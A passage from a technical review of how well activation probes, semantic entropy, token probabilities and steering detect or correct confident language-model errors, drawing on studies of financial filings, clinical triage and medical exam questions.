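|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's self-assessment | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other subject | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same subject | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same-subject probe plus a second model's activations | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

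Semantic entropy can do worse than chance at detecting errors that the model repeats in every sample, because these errors get the lowest possible score, while some right answers vary and score higher. If 80% of right answers were also unanimous, 80% of the pairs of a right answer and a repeated error would tie and count as half. The other 20% would be in the wrong order, giving an AUROC of 0.40. The probes were also less accurate on repeated errors, but stayed well above chance.

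For the last row, a second model read the first model's answer. This helps because the errors that one model repeats often differ from those that another repeats. Llama 3.1 70B repeated an error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B did the same. But when Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's activations, so the improvement doesn't show that the first model's activations contained more information.

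Testing agreement on groups of errors that were defined by agreement is partly circular. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, tried to separate how errors are grouped from how they are detected. They sampled three answers per question and distinguished errors with a majority answer, such as answering "baseball" all three times when asked a footballer's sport, from errors with no majority. Disagreement between the answers detected errors without a majority better than errors with one, by 0.35 to 0.46 AUROC. When they instead compared the wording or meaning of the full responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but errors without a majority were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

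Whether an error is repeated also depends on the model. Majority errors made up 16% to 77% of all errors in those 12 combinations. A bank therefore can't assume that resampling will work as well on its own model as it did on another.

Confident errors may make up a larger share of errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found in all ten comparisons that two independently sampled wrong answers were more likely to match when a model's reasoning mode was on. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adds that as models admit uncertainty more often, most of their remaining errors are confident ones.

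### The test on company filings

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about confident errors in finance. It uses two benchmarks of numerical questions about real company filings. Financial analysts wrote the questions in the larger one, from *FinQA* (2021), and many take more than one step of calculation. The other, TAT-QA, has shorter questions that more often ask for a figure from a table.

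Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters read an extract from a filing, reasoned step by step and gave a number. A program marked the number correct if it was within 2% of the reference answer, allowing for differences in units, such as 0.12 versus 12%. Wang then sampled eight more answers and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. The last column below is calculated from his counts.

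| Model, on FinQA | Accuracy | Unanimous answers | Share of unanimous answers that were wrong | Share of all errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% | 72% | 20% | 44% |

Asking Qwen the same question eight more times would fail to flag 62% of its errors. Resampling Llama, whose answers varied much more, would miss only 13% of its errors.

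The probe was a logistic regression on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged over all the tokens the model wrote. Wang compared it with three summaries of the token probabilities, the model's self-assessment, and a classifier trained on all four. He kept questions about the same document together when splitting the data into training and test sets, because separating them could inflate AUROC by up to 0.03. The results for unanimous answers follow, with the probe's lead over the best single output signal and the 95% interval for that lead.

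| Benchmark and model | Answers (wrong) | Best output signal | Output signals combined | Pre-generation probe | Probe on the answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3 | 2,503 (1,137) | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.151 (0.125 to 0.178) |
| FinQA, Llama 3.1 | 1,085 (329) | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.151 (0.098 to 0.201) |
| FinQA, Gemma 2 | 2,141 (861) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.131 (0.101 to 0.160) |
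| TAT-QA, Qwen3 | 459 (74) | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 | 0.058 (−0.034 to 0.118) |
| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 | 307 (44) | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.121 (−0.011 to 0.205) |
| TAT-QA, Gemma 2 | 434 (72) | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 | 0.091 (0.002 to 0.164) |

On FinQA, the probe's lead is clear for all three models. Its advantage on TAT-QA is unproven, because there were so few confident errors that two of the three intervals include zero.

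The probe's advantage is also specific to confident answers. These were selected by agreement, which puts the output signals at a disadvantage because they tend to measure the same thing. Over all FinQA answers, the probe's lead in AUROC over the combined output signals was 0.08 for Qwen, 0.05 for Gemma and only 0.02 for Llama. For Llama, output consistency alone had an AUROC of 0.82, better than the probe's 0.76, though it requires generating eight extra answers per question. When reviewers could check 20% of all answers, the probe's ranking caught 45% of Qwen's errors, compared with 38% for the combined output signals, but the two were equal for Llama.

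Wang also sorted the confident errors by cause. The 10.7% answer to the revenue question would be a computation error, in which the model finds the right figures but calculates the wrong result. The probe detected computation errors with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, while the combined output signals scored 0.50 to 0.56. The probe did better on answers with the wrong sign, scoring 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.61 for the output signals. The gap was smaller when the model had left out a figure it needed, for example because it read the wrong year.

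This fits the arithmetic results of Sun and colleagues, who could recover the correct digit from a model's activations even when the model was about to write a wrong one. In both cases, the prompt contains all the information needed for the right answer. Wang did not test whether his models' activations also contained the correct result, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

### How much of the lead could come from the text

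Some of what a probe detects could also be found in the text, and Wang ran several controls for this. With shuffled labels, the probe's score fell to about 0.5, as expected. With activations from before the model's first layer, which contain no information about context, it scored 0.62 to 0.67.

The most revealing control used a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. This copy had learned nothing about language or finance, so a probe on its activations could use only surface features of the text. That probe still had an AUROC of 0.625 in a pilot with 800 FinQA questions, about as good as the best output signal on confident answers. Part of the lead that the probe on the trained model has over the output signals may therefore come from surface features that those signals don't capture.

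The probe's lead on confident FinQA answers is 0.08 to 0.14 when compared with the pilot's 0.625 instead. This comparison is rough because the pilot included unsure answers and didn't keep questions about the same document together.

Wang did not test a predictor that uses the text itself. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a suitable one, a classifier that uses eleven features of the written reasoning, including the number and length of sentences and how often the model checks or reverses a step. A good text classifier could outperform a probe on a random network, as Villuri and colleagues' ten text features outperformed their probes.

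The pre-generation probe scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers without access to anything the model wrote, so the form of the answer can't explain its success. It can't distinguish between sampled answers to the same question, which is usually a handicap but hardly matters here because all the sampled answers agree. However, the probe may have learned which kinds of question tend to cause confident errors, and a classifier given only the question might learn the same thing. Without testing such a classifier, it is unclear how much of the remaining lead requires activations.

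Some reference answers are also wrong. Wang estimated that 4% to 6% of his correctness labels were wrong. In a review of 100 apparent errors on FinQA, *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) attributes 7% to a faulty question or reference answer. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time appears to make a confident error, so wrong labels may be more common among unanimous answers. These labels would probably make the probe look worse than it is.

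The results may not carry over to other kinds of use. Wang turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, and Althoubi's findings suggest that turning it on would change how often errors repeat. Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on the other lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC, and usually did worse than the output signals on the benchmark they were tested on.

### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such losses. The researchers trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers tested each model on topics left out of that training.

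They calculated accuracy and output consistency directly from the model's probabilities for the M options:

accuracy = p(correct option)

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the probabilities, calculated with the same formula as before but treating each option as its own group. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.97 and each of three other options 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the right option is A and 0.01 if it is B.

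Training raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the test topics from 0.04 to 0.73. On medical and academic questions, however, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, trained on other medical subjects and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin conditions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The two measures usually agree because a competent model is mostly right when it is consistent. Where they disagreed, the model predicted high accuracy for many questions that it reliably got wrong. It never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its true accuracy was often close to zero.

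Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test topic was easy multiplication, which is close to the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training data. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and academic questions, the models' predictions again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across individual questions, the predictions followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

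The order in which the models learned also suggests this. On medical and academic questions, they first learned to predict consistency. With more training, they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over to the test topics. They had apparently memorised which questions they got wrong rather than learned a general sign of error.

A simple leak of the output probabilities can't explain the result. The predictor first read activations at the end of the network, where those probabilities are easy to recover. When Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment halfway through the network, the predictions still followed consistency, and the better tracking of accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

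For an auditor, this means a high overall correlation can hide a failure to predict confident errors. A model trained to predict its accuracy on company filings might rate its repeated errors in insurance contracts as safe. But Yax and colleagues trained these self-reports by adding small sets of weights to the models while training the linear readout, so the results don't show what a probe could find in an unchanged model. Their models also answered factual questions without written reasoning, whereas Wang's models calculated answers from a document.

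### What a confident error leaves in the activations

Yax and colleagues suggest that highly consistent errors may not be detectable from a model's internal activations, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Tan and colleagues' probes are evidence against a strong version of this claim, because they scored 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors in a subject they had not been trained on.

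Whether a confident error can be detected may depend on its cause. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents models that assign high probability to wrong answers even though they have the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) separates these cases from missing knowledge by checking whether the model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, then testing whether different wording leads it to answer incorrectly. A probe might detect the knowledge the model failed to use, but there is none to detect if the model only ever learned the wrong fact.

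The errors from strong associations that Cheang and colleagues studied are among the hardest to detect. Fine-tuning the model to decline questions it would get wrong also worked less well for these errors. The model learned to refuse only 33% of the questions that led to them, compared with 82% of the questions that led to other errors.

Activations carry some information about confident errors. The best financial evidence is from FinQA, where probes detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 across three models and more than 2,300 errors. This moderate signal can help decide which answers to review first, but it is not strong enough to approve the rest without checking. The probes were trained and tested on the same kind of question, and some of the signal may be available from the text alone.

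## Detecting an error and correcting it, tested on clinical triage

A probe that flags a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. Using the same information to correct the answer automatically would be more useful. Researchers have tried this by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. In medicine, the most detailed test concerns triage, which separates patients who need urgent attention from those who don't. The best method in that test corrected about a quarter of the cases in which the model had missed a hazard, though that figure is uncertain.

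### One steering step

Steering usually adds a scaled direction to an activation. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the step as:

h' = h + a‖h‖w

Here h is the activation, w is a direction of length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of h (the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries). The strength a sets the size of the push relative to ‖h‖. The model continues its computation from h' instead of h, and its weights stay the same.

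Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and w = (0.8, −0.6). With a strength of 0.2, the push is 0.2 × 5 × w = (0.8, −0.6), so h' = (3.8, 3.4). A probe with weights w gives h a score of 0 and h' a score of 1. Adding a positive multiple of w always raises w·h, so the higher score is no evidence that the answer improved.

The push's effect on the answer depends on the rest of the model. Suppose the model's final activation h is (3, 4) before the push, and the margin between YES and NO is u·h, with u = (0.6, 0.8). Because w is perpendicular to u, the push changes the probe's score but leaves the margin at 5, so the answer stays the same. If the push comes at an earlier layer, later layers may amplify, redirect or cancel it.

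Real models can come close to this extreme. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated invented names from real ones from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it barely changed what the model did. Steering along a different direction, associated with refusing to answer, changed the model's behaviour, but that direction was a weak detector. In four models, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.12 to 0.20, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

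### The triage test

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, covering 18 kinds of hazard, such as drug interactions, severe allergic reactions and overdoses in children. The other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged each case independently and settled disagreements by consensus. They judged 144 cases hazardous and 256 harmless.

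The models replied in free text. A program counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, caught 51 hazards (35%) and raised 78 false alarms.

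The activations seemed to contain much more information. Basu and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations over all the tokens in each case and trained logistic regression probes on these averages to predict the physicians' verdict. The best probe, at layer 23 of 28, had an AUROC of 0.982 on cases it was not trained on.

They then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. In Steerling, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard to fixed values. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards. The other two methods, activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", were nearly the same. Both subtracted Qwen's average activation for missed hazards from its average for caught hazards, then added the resulting direction to the last token's activation. The main difference was the layer, 22 for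 patching and 23 for the vector.

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in Steerling, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
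| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the cases the physician wrote. Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones, and the "best" setting switched the hazard concepts off. Almost all of Steerling's concepts were close to zero on every case, so they probably had little influence on its replies.

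Edits made with the sparse autoencoder changed no verdicts, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues think that later layers compensated for the edits, but the edits may also have been too small or never have taken effect. They report no check with an edit already known to change the model's replies.

### What the gap measures

Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity of the model's replies, 45.1%, from the probe's AUROC, 98.2%, and call the difference of 53 percentage points a gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But the two measures aren't comparable, because AUROC covers all thresholds, while sensitivity, the share of hazards caught, applies to a single threshold and ignores false alarms. For replies that either flag a case or don't, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and the share of harmless cases correctly left unflagged. For Qwen's replies this is (0.451 + 0.844)/2,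 or 0.65, compared with 0.98 for the probe. By accuracy, the probe was right on 96% of cases and the replies on 70%. The difference is large on both measures and still needs explaining.

Some of the hazards were counted as missed because of gaps in the program's list of phrases. In the prompt, a care coordinator had passed on the patient's message, so a natural reply was to advise contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". The list contained "call your doctor" but no phrases in the third person. A refined version of the program raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729, reducing the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39.

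The probe's score may also be inflated, because hazards were far more common in one source than in the other.

| Source | Hazards | Harmless cases | Share of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 | 66% |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 | 6% |

A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real messages, and gave every invented case the higher risk score, would reach an AUROC of 0.83. Of the 144 hazards, 132 are invented cases, and of the 256 harmless cases, 188 are real messages. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is the average of these two proportions. Invented cases and real messages probably differ in length, vocabulary and spelling, so a probe could easily pick up the source without detecting any danger to the patient.

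The results by layer strengthen this suspicion. The probe's AUROC was 0.964 at layer 0 and lowest at layer 3, where it was 0.954. Nearly all of the signal was therefore available before the model had done most of its computation. An average over all tokens at such an early layer mainly reflects which words the case contains. A classifier trained on the words alone might have done about as well, but Basu and colleagues did not test one. They also did not report the probe's AUROC separately for written cases and real messages.

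Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, converted the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients into text and asked two models about sepsis, irregular heartbeat and heart failure. The models' token probabilities and stated probabilities had average AUROCs of about 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the models' last-layer activations did much better, but the same kind of classifier trained on the original measurements did better still. This shows that the activations preserved information from the input, but not that the models had worked out the diagnosis.

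The 0.982 also concerns the hazard in the patient's case, not the model's mistake. The relevant figure for predicting errors is 0.814, the AUROC with which the separator vector distinguished hazards Qwen caught from those it missed.

The AUROC would probably be lower than 0.814 on new patients, but these results don't show by how much. Basu and colleagues built the vector from all 65 caught and 79 missed hazards and describe no separate test cases for it. Each activation has 3,584 numbers, so the difference between the two groups' mean activations can fit chance patterns in only 144 cases. Even if the activations varied equally in just 20 independent directions, random labels would give an AUROC of about 0.70 on the cases used to compute the difference.

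The probe could still be useful as an independent monitor of incoming cases, as Basu and colleagues suggest. A system could raise a warning when the probe predicts a hazard and the reply mentions none, much as Sun and colleagues compared two predicted digits to detect arithmetic errors. Such a monitor would need testing on real messages, where Qwen's own replies caught only 3 of 12 hazards and raised 18 false alarms. Twelve hazards are too few to measure a monitor's sensitivity precisely.

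### What counted as a fix

The best steering result, with 19 cases fixed and 4 lost, is better than the results from random directions at lower strengths. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 1, the vector, the patching and the random direction each fixed as many cases as they lost, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. The baseline replies were sampled at temperature 1, while the steered model always took its highest-scoring token, and this difference alone may have changed some verdicts.

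The phrase list is a more serious problem. If the refined program found only 39 missed hazards, at least 40 of the original 79 "misses" were replies that did recommend action. Steering could make one of these count as a fix just by changing "the patient's provider" to "your provider". Basu and colleagues point out that they applied the same list to steered and unsteered replies, but this doesn't show that the fixes were medical corrections.

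They also report the effect of steering only on the hazards. A model that sent every patient to a doctor would fix all 79 misses and lose no correct detections, but it would raise 256 false alarms. Without the number of false alarms under steering, readers cannot tell whether the model became better at separating hazards from harmless cases or just recommended urgent care more often. The difference would matter a lot to a clinic, since most of its messages are harmless.

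The 19 fixes also came from the cases used to construct the vector. Given these problems, the true correction rate could be well below 24%, and a better designed intervention might correct more errors.

### Why a good probe can steer badly

A probe succeeds by finding whatever separates two groups most reliably, which may not be what the model uses to choose its answer. Sadeghi and Becker examined this with a series of directions that runs from a near-optimal probe to the plain difference of means. When the numbers in an activation vary independently, each entry of the direction is:

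w_i = d_i / (s_i² + λ)

Here d_i is the difference between the two groups' averages for that number, s_i² is its variance within the groups, and λ is a setting. The result is then scaled to length 1. A small λ gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot, while a very large λ weights all of them nearly equally, so the result is close to the difference of means.

In the six-answer example that compared the difference of means with logistic regression, the groups differed by 2 on the first number and by 1 on the second. The first number had a variance of 16, and the second did not vary within the groups. With λ = 1, the entries of the probe's direction are 2/17 and 1/1, or about 0.12 and 1, so the probe relies mostly on the second number, as logistic regression did. With λ = 100, they are 2/116 and 1/100, or about 0.017 and 0.010, close to the 2-to-1 ratio of the difference of means. Steering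 with the λ = 1 direction barely changes the first number, so it will have little effect if the later layers choose the answer mainly from that number.

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Stronger steering has more side effects, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

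Correcting wrong answers is also difficult because they need different repairs. In Miglani and colleagues' example, one failing program may need a different loop condition and another a missing update, so a single direction averaged over many failures can't specify which change to make. They tested such a direction on DiffuCoder, a model that writes code by repeatedly revising a partly masked program. It solved 43.3% of tasks without steering and 42.9% with random pushes. Steering along the direction made the code worse both ways. The model solved 38.8% of tasks when steered towards the activations of passing programs and 29.8% when steered towards those of failing programs.

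Later layers can also undo a change to the activations. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports preliminary experiments with a direction that predicted invented content with about 80% accuracy. Removing this direction from the activations did not prevent the errors, because later layers rebuilt the signal. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds that a layer can contain the relevant information in a form the output step can't use directly, and that steering is unlikely to work at such a layer.

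The most negative result comes from *Detection Without Correction*, by Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026). They asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions each and steered them at six strengths. Steering corrected none of the roughly 180 to 450 errors that each model made. The researchers steered only one token's activation at one layer, and they acknowledge that a better calibrated intervention might have worked. Even a random disturbance sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the absence of corrections could mean that the steering had little effect on the answers.

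### Steering on medical exam questions

Liu (2026) tested steering under more favourable conditions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. His main model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered medical licensing questions with written reasoning, ten times each. He focused on wrong answers to questions that the model got right in at least six of the ten runs. The model could evidently answer these questions correctly, so a small change to its activations might have been enough to correct the errors.

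He tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, layers and strength. None reliably improved accuracy, although 38% to 56% of the answers changed in the three conditions he examined in detail. He also steered the model along a direction associated with refusing requests, and this worked as expected, so the method could change behaviour.

Steering every question along the direction shared by all kinds of error reduced accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Removing the direction associated with the recoverable errors fixed 131 answers but broke 177, reducing accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu found that about 88% of the direction for the recoverable errors overlapped with the general direction from wrong answers to right ones. One explanation is that the model uses the same directions to solve the questions,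 so any edit strong enough to have an effect also interferes with solving them.

Repeated sampling worked much better. Taking the majority answer from ten runs raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%. Liu selected errors for which the majority answer was right, so this method necessarily fixes them, but the gain over the whole test set does not depend on that selection. For questions answered YES or NO, a hospital could also check whether moving the output threshold fixes the errors before trying to steer the model.

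### Edits that depend on the case

Fixed directions are only one kind of intervention, and there is contrary evidence from a more flexible kind. Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024), in *FACTCHECKMATE*, combined detection and repair in one system. A small neural network read a model's activations for the question and predicted whether the coming answer would be wrong. If an error seemed likely, a second network calculated a change for the last token's activation:

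h' = h + g(h)

The change g(h) depends on the activation, so it can differ between questions. To train the second network, the researchers recorded the model's activation after it had read the question together with the correct answer. The network learned to move the activation for the question alone towards the recorded one. The researchers changed the activation only at the first step of generating the response.

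On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, detection was 70% to 73% accurate across six models using only the question, compared with 50% for guessing. The words alone explain this result less easily than they might explain the triage result. When the researchers trained the detector on Llama 2 7B's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer processes them, accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 70.9% to 52.3%. This drop doesn't justify their conclusion that question difficulty played no part. An average of word embeddings can't show that a familiar set of words forms a hard question, but a good text classifier might have recognised this.

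The repair was tested on general-knowledge questions from NQ-open. GPT-4o compared answers with and without the repair, and preferred those with it in at least 60% of comparisons for every model. The headline claim that answers became 34.4% more factual is a difference in these win rates, not a gain in accuracy, and it doesn't measure how many correct answers the repair made wrong. The medical figures measure error detection, so they aren't evidence that the repair would help a clinician.

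Liu also tried a learned change of this type on his medical questions. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 percentage points, while his fixed directions gained essentially nothing. This supports the idea that a correction has to depend on the case. But losing 104 right answers to gain 140 is a poor trade in medicine, where a clinician may already have been relying on the ones that were lost.

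### Steering towards "I don't know"

A less ambitious use of steering is to make a model withhold an answer it would get wrong, which doesn't require specifying a different repair for each error. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models 4,000 factual questions and allowed them to reply "I don't know". They took the average activation for questions that a model could not answer correctly in six attempts, subtracted the average for questions it could, and steered along the difference. The figures below show the resulting increase, in percentage points, in how often the models declined to answer.

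| Answer before steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and rarely repeated | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Wrong, and repeated in at least four of five samples | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Right | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering removed many uncertain errors and suppressed few right answers, but it had little effect on confident errors. For Llama, it suppressed a larger share of right answers than of confident errors.

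Steering rarely produced a correct answer. Among errors where the model had answered correctly in at least one of five other samples, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models, while random pushes corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each model had only 33 to 71 such errors, so these differences mean little.

Using a probe to choose which questions to steer can limit the harm. With Llama, steering only the questions that the probe flagged reduced the loss of right answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors. Choosing questions by the spread of the model's first-token probabilities instead kept 90% of the benefit, with a little under half the loss of right answers that came from steering every question. Neither method was better across all three models.

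### Confidence on medical questions

If correction is unreliable, a hospital still needs to decide which answers to review, and the model's output provides a simple baseline for deciding. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model chose an option without writing out its reasoning and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

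| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Stated confidence was of little use because the models nearly always gave a high number, with median ratings from 90 to 100. The probability a model assigned to its chosen letter was a much better guide for all nine models, and it tended to work better in the more accurate ones.

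GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. The best threshold put 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones in the high-probability group. A reviewer who checked only the remaining answers would read about 28% of the total and find 87% of the errors. About 98% of the unchecked answers would be right. These figures are slightly optimistic because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the threshold using the same questions.

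The method may not transfer to other languages or formats. On questions from mainland China, the AUROC of token probability was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The method also requires access to token probabilities, so the researchers had to leave out Claude and Gemini, which did not provide them at the time.

Written reasoning seems to weaken the signal too. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering in Liu's test, the best of five simple uncertainty measures had an AUROC of 0.569. After writing a long argument for option B, a model may assign B a high probability whether or not the argument is sound.

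Liu's probe did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.610 on the same test. It had scored 0.716 on held-out answers from the training questions, and Liu attributes most of the decline to testing at a lower temperature and with a different proportion of wrong answers. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, but changing the prompt reduced the model's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Agreement between ten answers did much better than any of these, with an AUROC of 0.804.

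The probe's weak signal had some practical value. Keeping only the 60% of answers it rated safest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%, though more than a quarter of the kept answers were still wrong. This is almost the same accuracy as the majority vote, with only one run per question, but it leaves 40% of the questions for a clinician.

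## Whether a predictor works on new subjects, prompts and model versions

A probe's test score only applies to data similar to the test data. Researchers call it distribution shift when the data a predictor is used on differs from the data it was built on. The subject can change, as when a bank builds a predictor on annual reports and then uses it on insurance contracts. The wording of the prompt can change while the questions stay the same, or users may start writing in another language. The developer may also release a new version of the model, which changes the activations. These changes often happen together. For example, a hospital that upgrades its model will probably rewrite its prompts too.

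### Losing the threshold, the ranking or both

Suppose a new prompt template adds the same list of numbers, c, to every activation. Every score then changes by the same amount:

w·(h + c) + b = (w·h + b) + w·c

On new data, the ranking and the AUROC can stay the same while the old threshold is in the wrong place. The ranking fails when something that was correlated with errors in the old data no longer is in the new data. In the following example, higher scores mean higher risk, and a reviewer sees every answer that scores above 1.5.

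| Situation | Scores of wrong answers | Scores of right answers | AUROC | Answers the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | Both wrong answers |
| Every score rises by 2 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 | 1 | All four answers |
| The order changes | 2, 0 | 3, 1 | 0.25 | One wrong, one right |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a clear case of a threshold failing on a new subject. Their probe for Ministral 8B, trained on trivia questions, had an AUROC of 0.84 on questions about which country a city is in. But with a threshold chosen on the trivia questions, its accuracy on the city questions was 50%, no better than guessing. A probe and threshold fitted to the city questions reached 77%.

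If a probe still ranks cases correctly but its threshold no longer works, the fix is fairly easy because the user only has to choose a new threshold. Users usually have to train a new probe if the ranking itself is no longer correct.

### From trivia to other questions

The same researchers ran one of the broadest tests of correctness probes on new subjects. For each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed a difference-of-means direction on trivia questions, using activations recorded before the model generated an answer. They then applied the direction unchanged to five other sets of questions.

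They compared it with two baselines. One was a text classifier, a logistic regression trained on the same trivia questions. Its inputs were lists of numbers from a separate OpenAI model that represent a text's meaning. The other baseline was the confidence that each of the six models stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
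|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

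The text classifier beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe beat both baselines in 22 of 24 comparisons on the next four sets. A test on familiar questions would therefore have favoured the text classifier, which did worse on new ones. The probe also needed little training data. About 160 trivia questions were enough for solid results, and training on 2,560 worked as well as training on all 48,540.

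Some of the probe's success may come from predicting when a model will reply "I don't know". Some models gave this reply to certain questions, and those questions had the lowest probe scores. The researchers counted these replies as wrong, but a user can spot them without a probe.

No method worked well on the GSM8K maths problems. The models solved only 11% to 44% of them, which suggests that they wrote out little or no working, so the loss of signal with longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the poor results. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did find some signal, with 65% to 67% accuracy, while those trained on trivia were about 50% accurate. A probe trained on general knowledge might therefore help a pharmacist with a question about what a drug is for, but not with one that requires a dose calculation.

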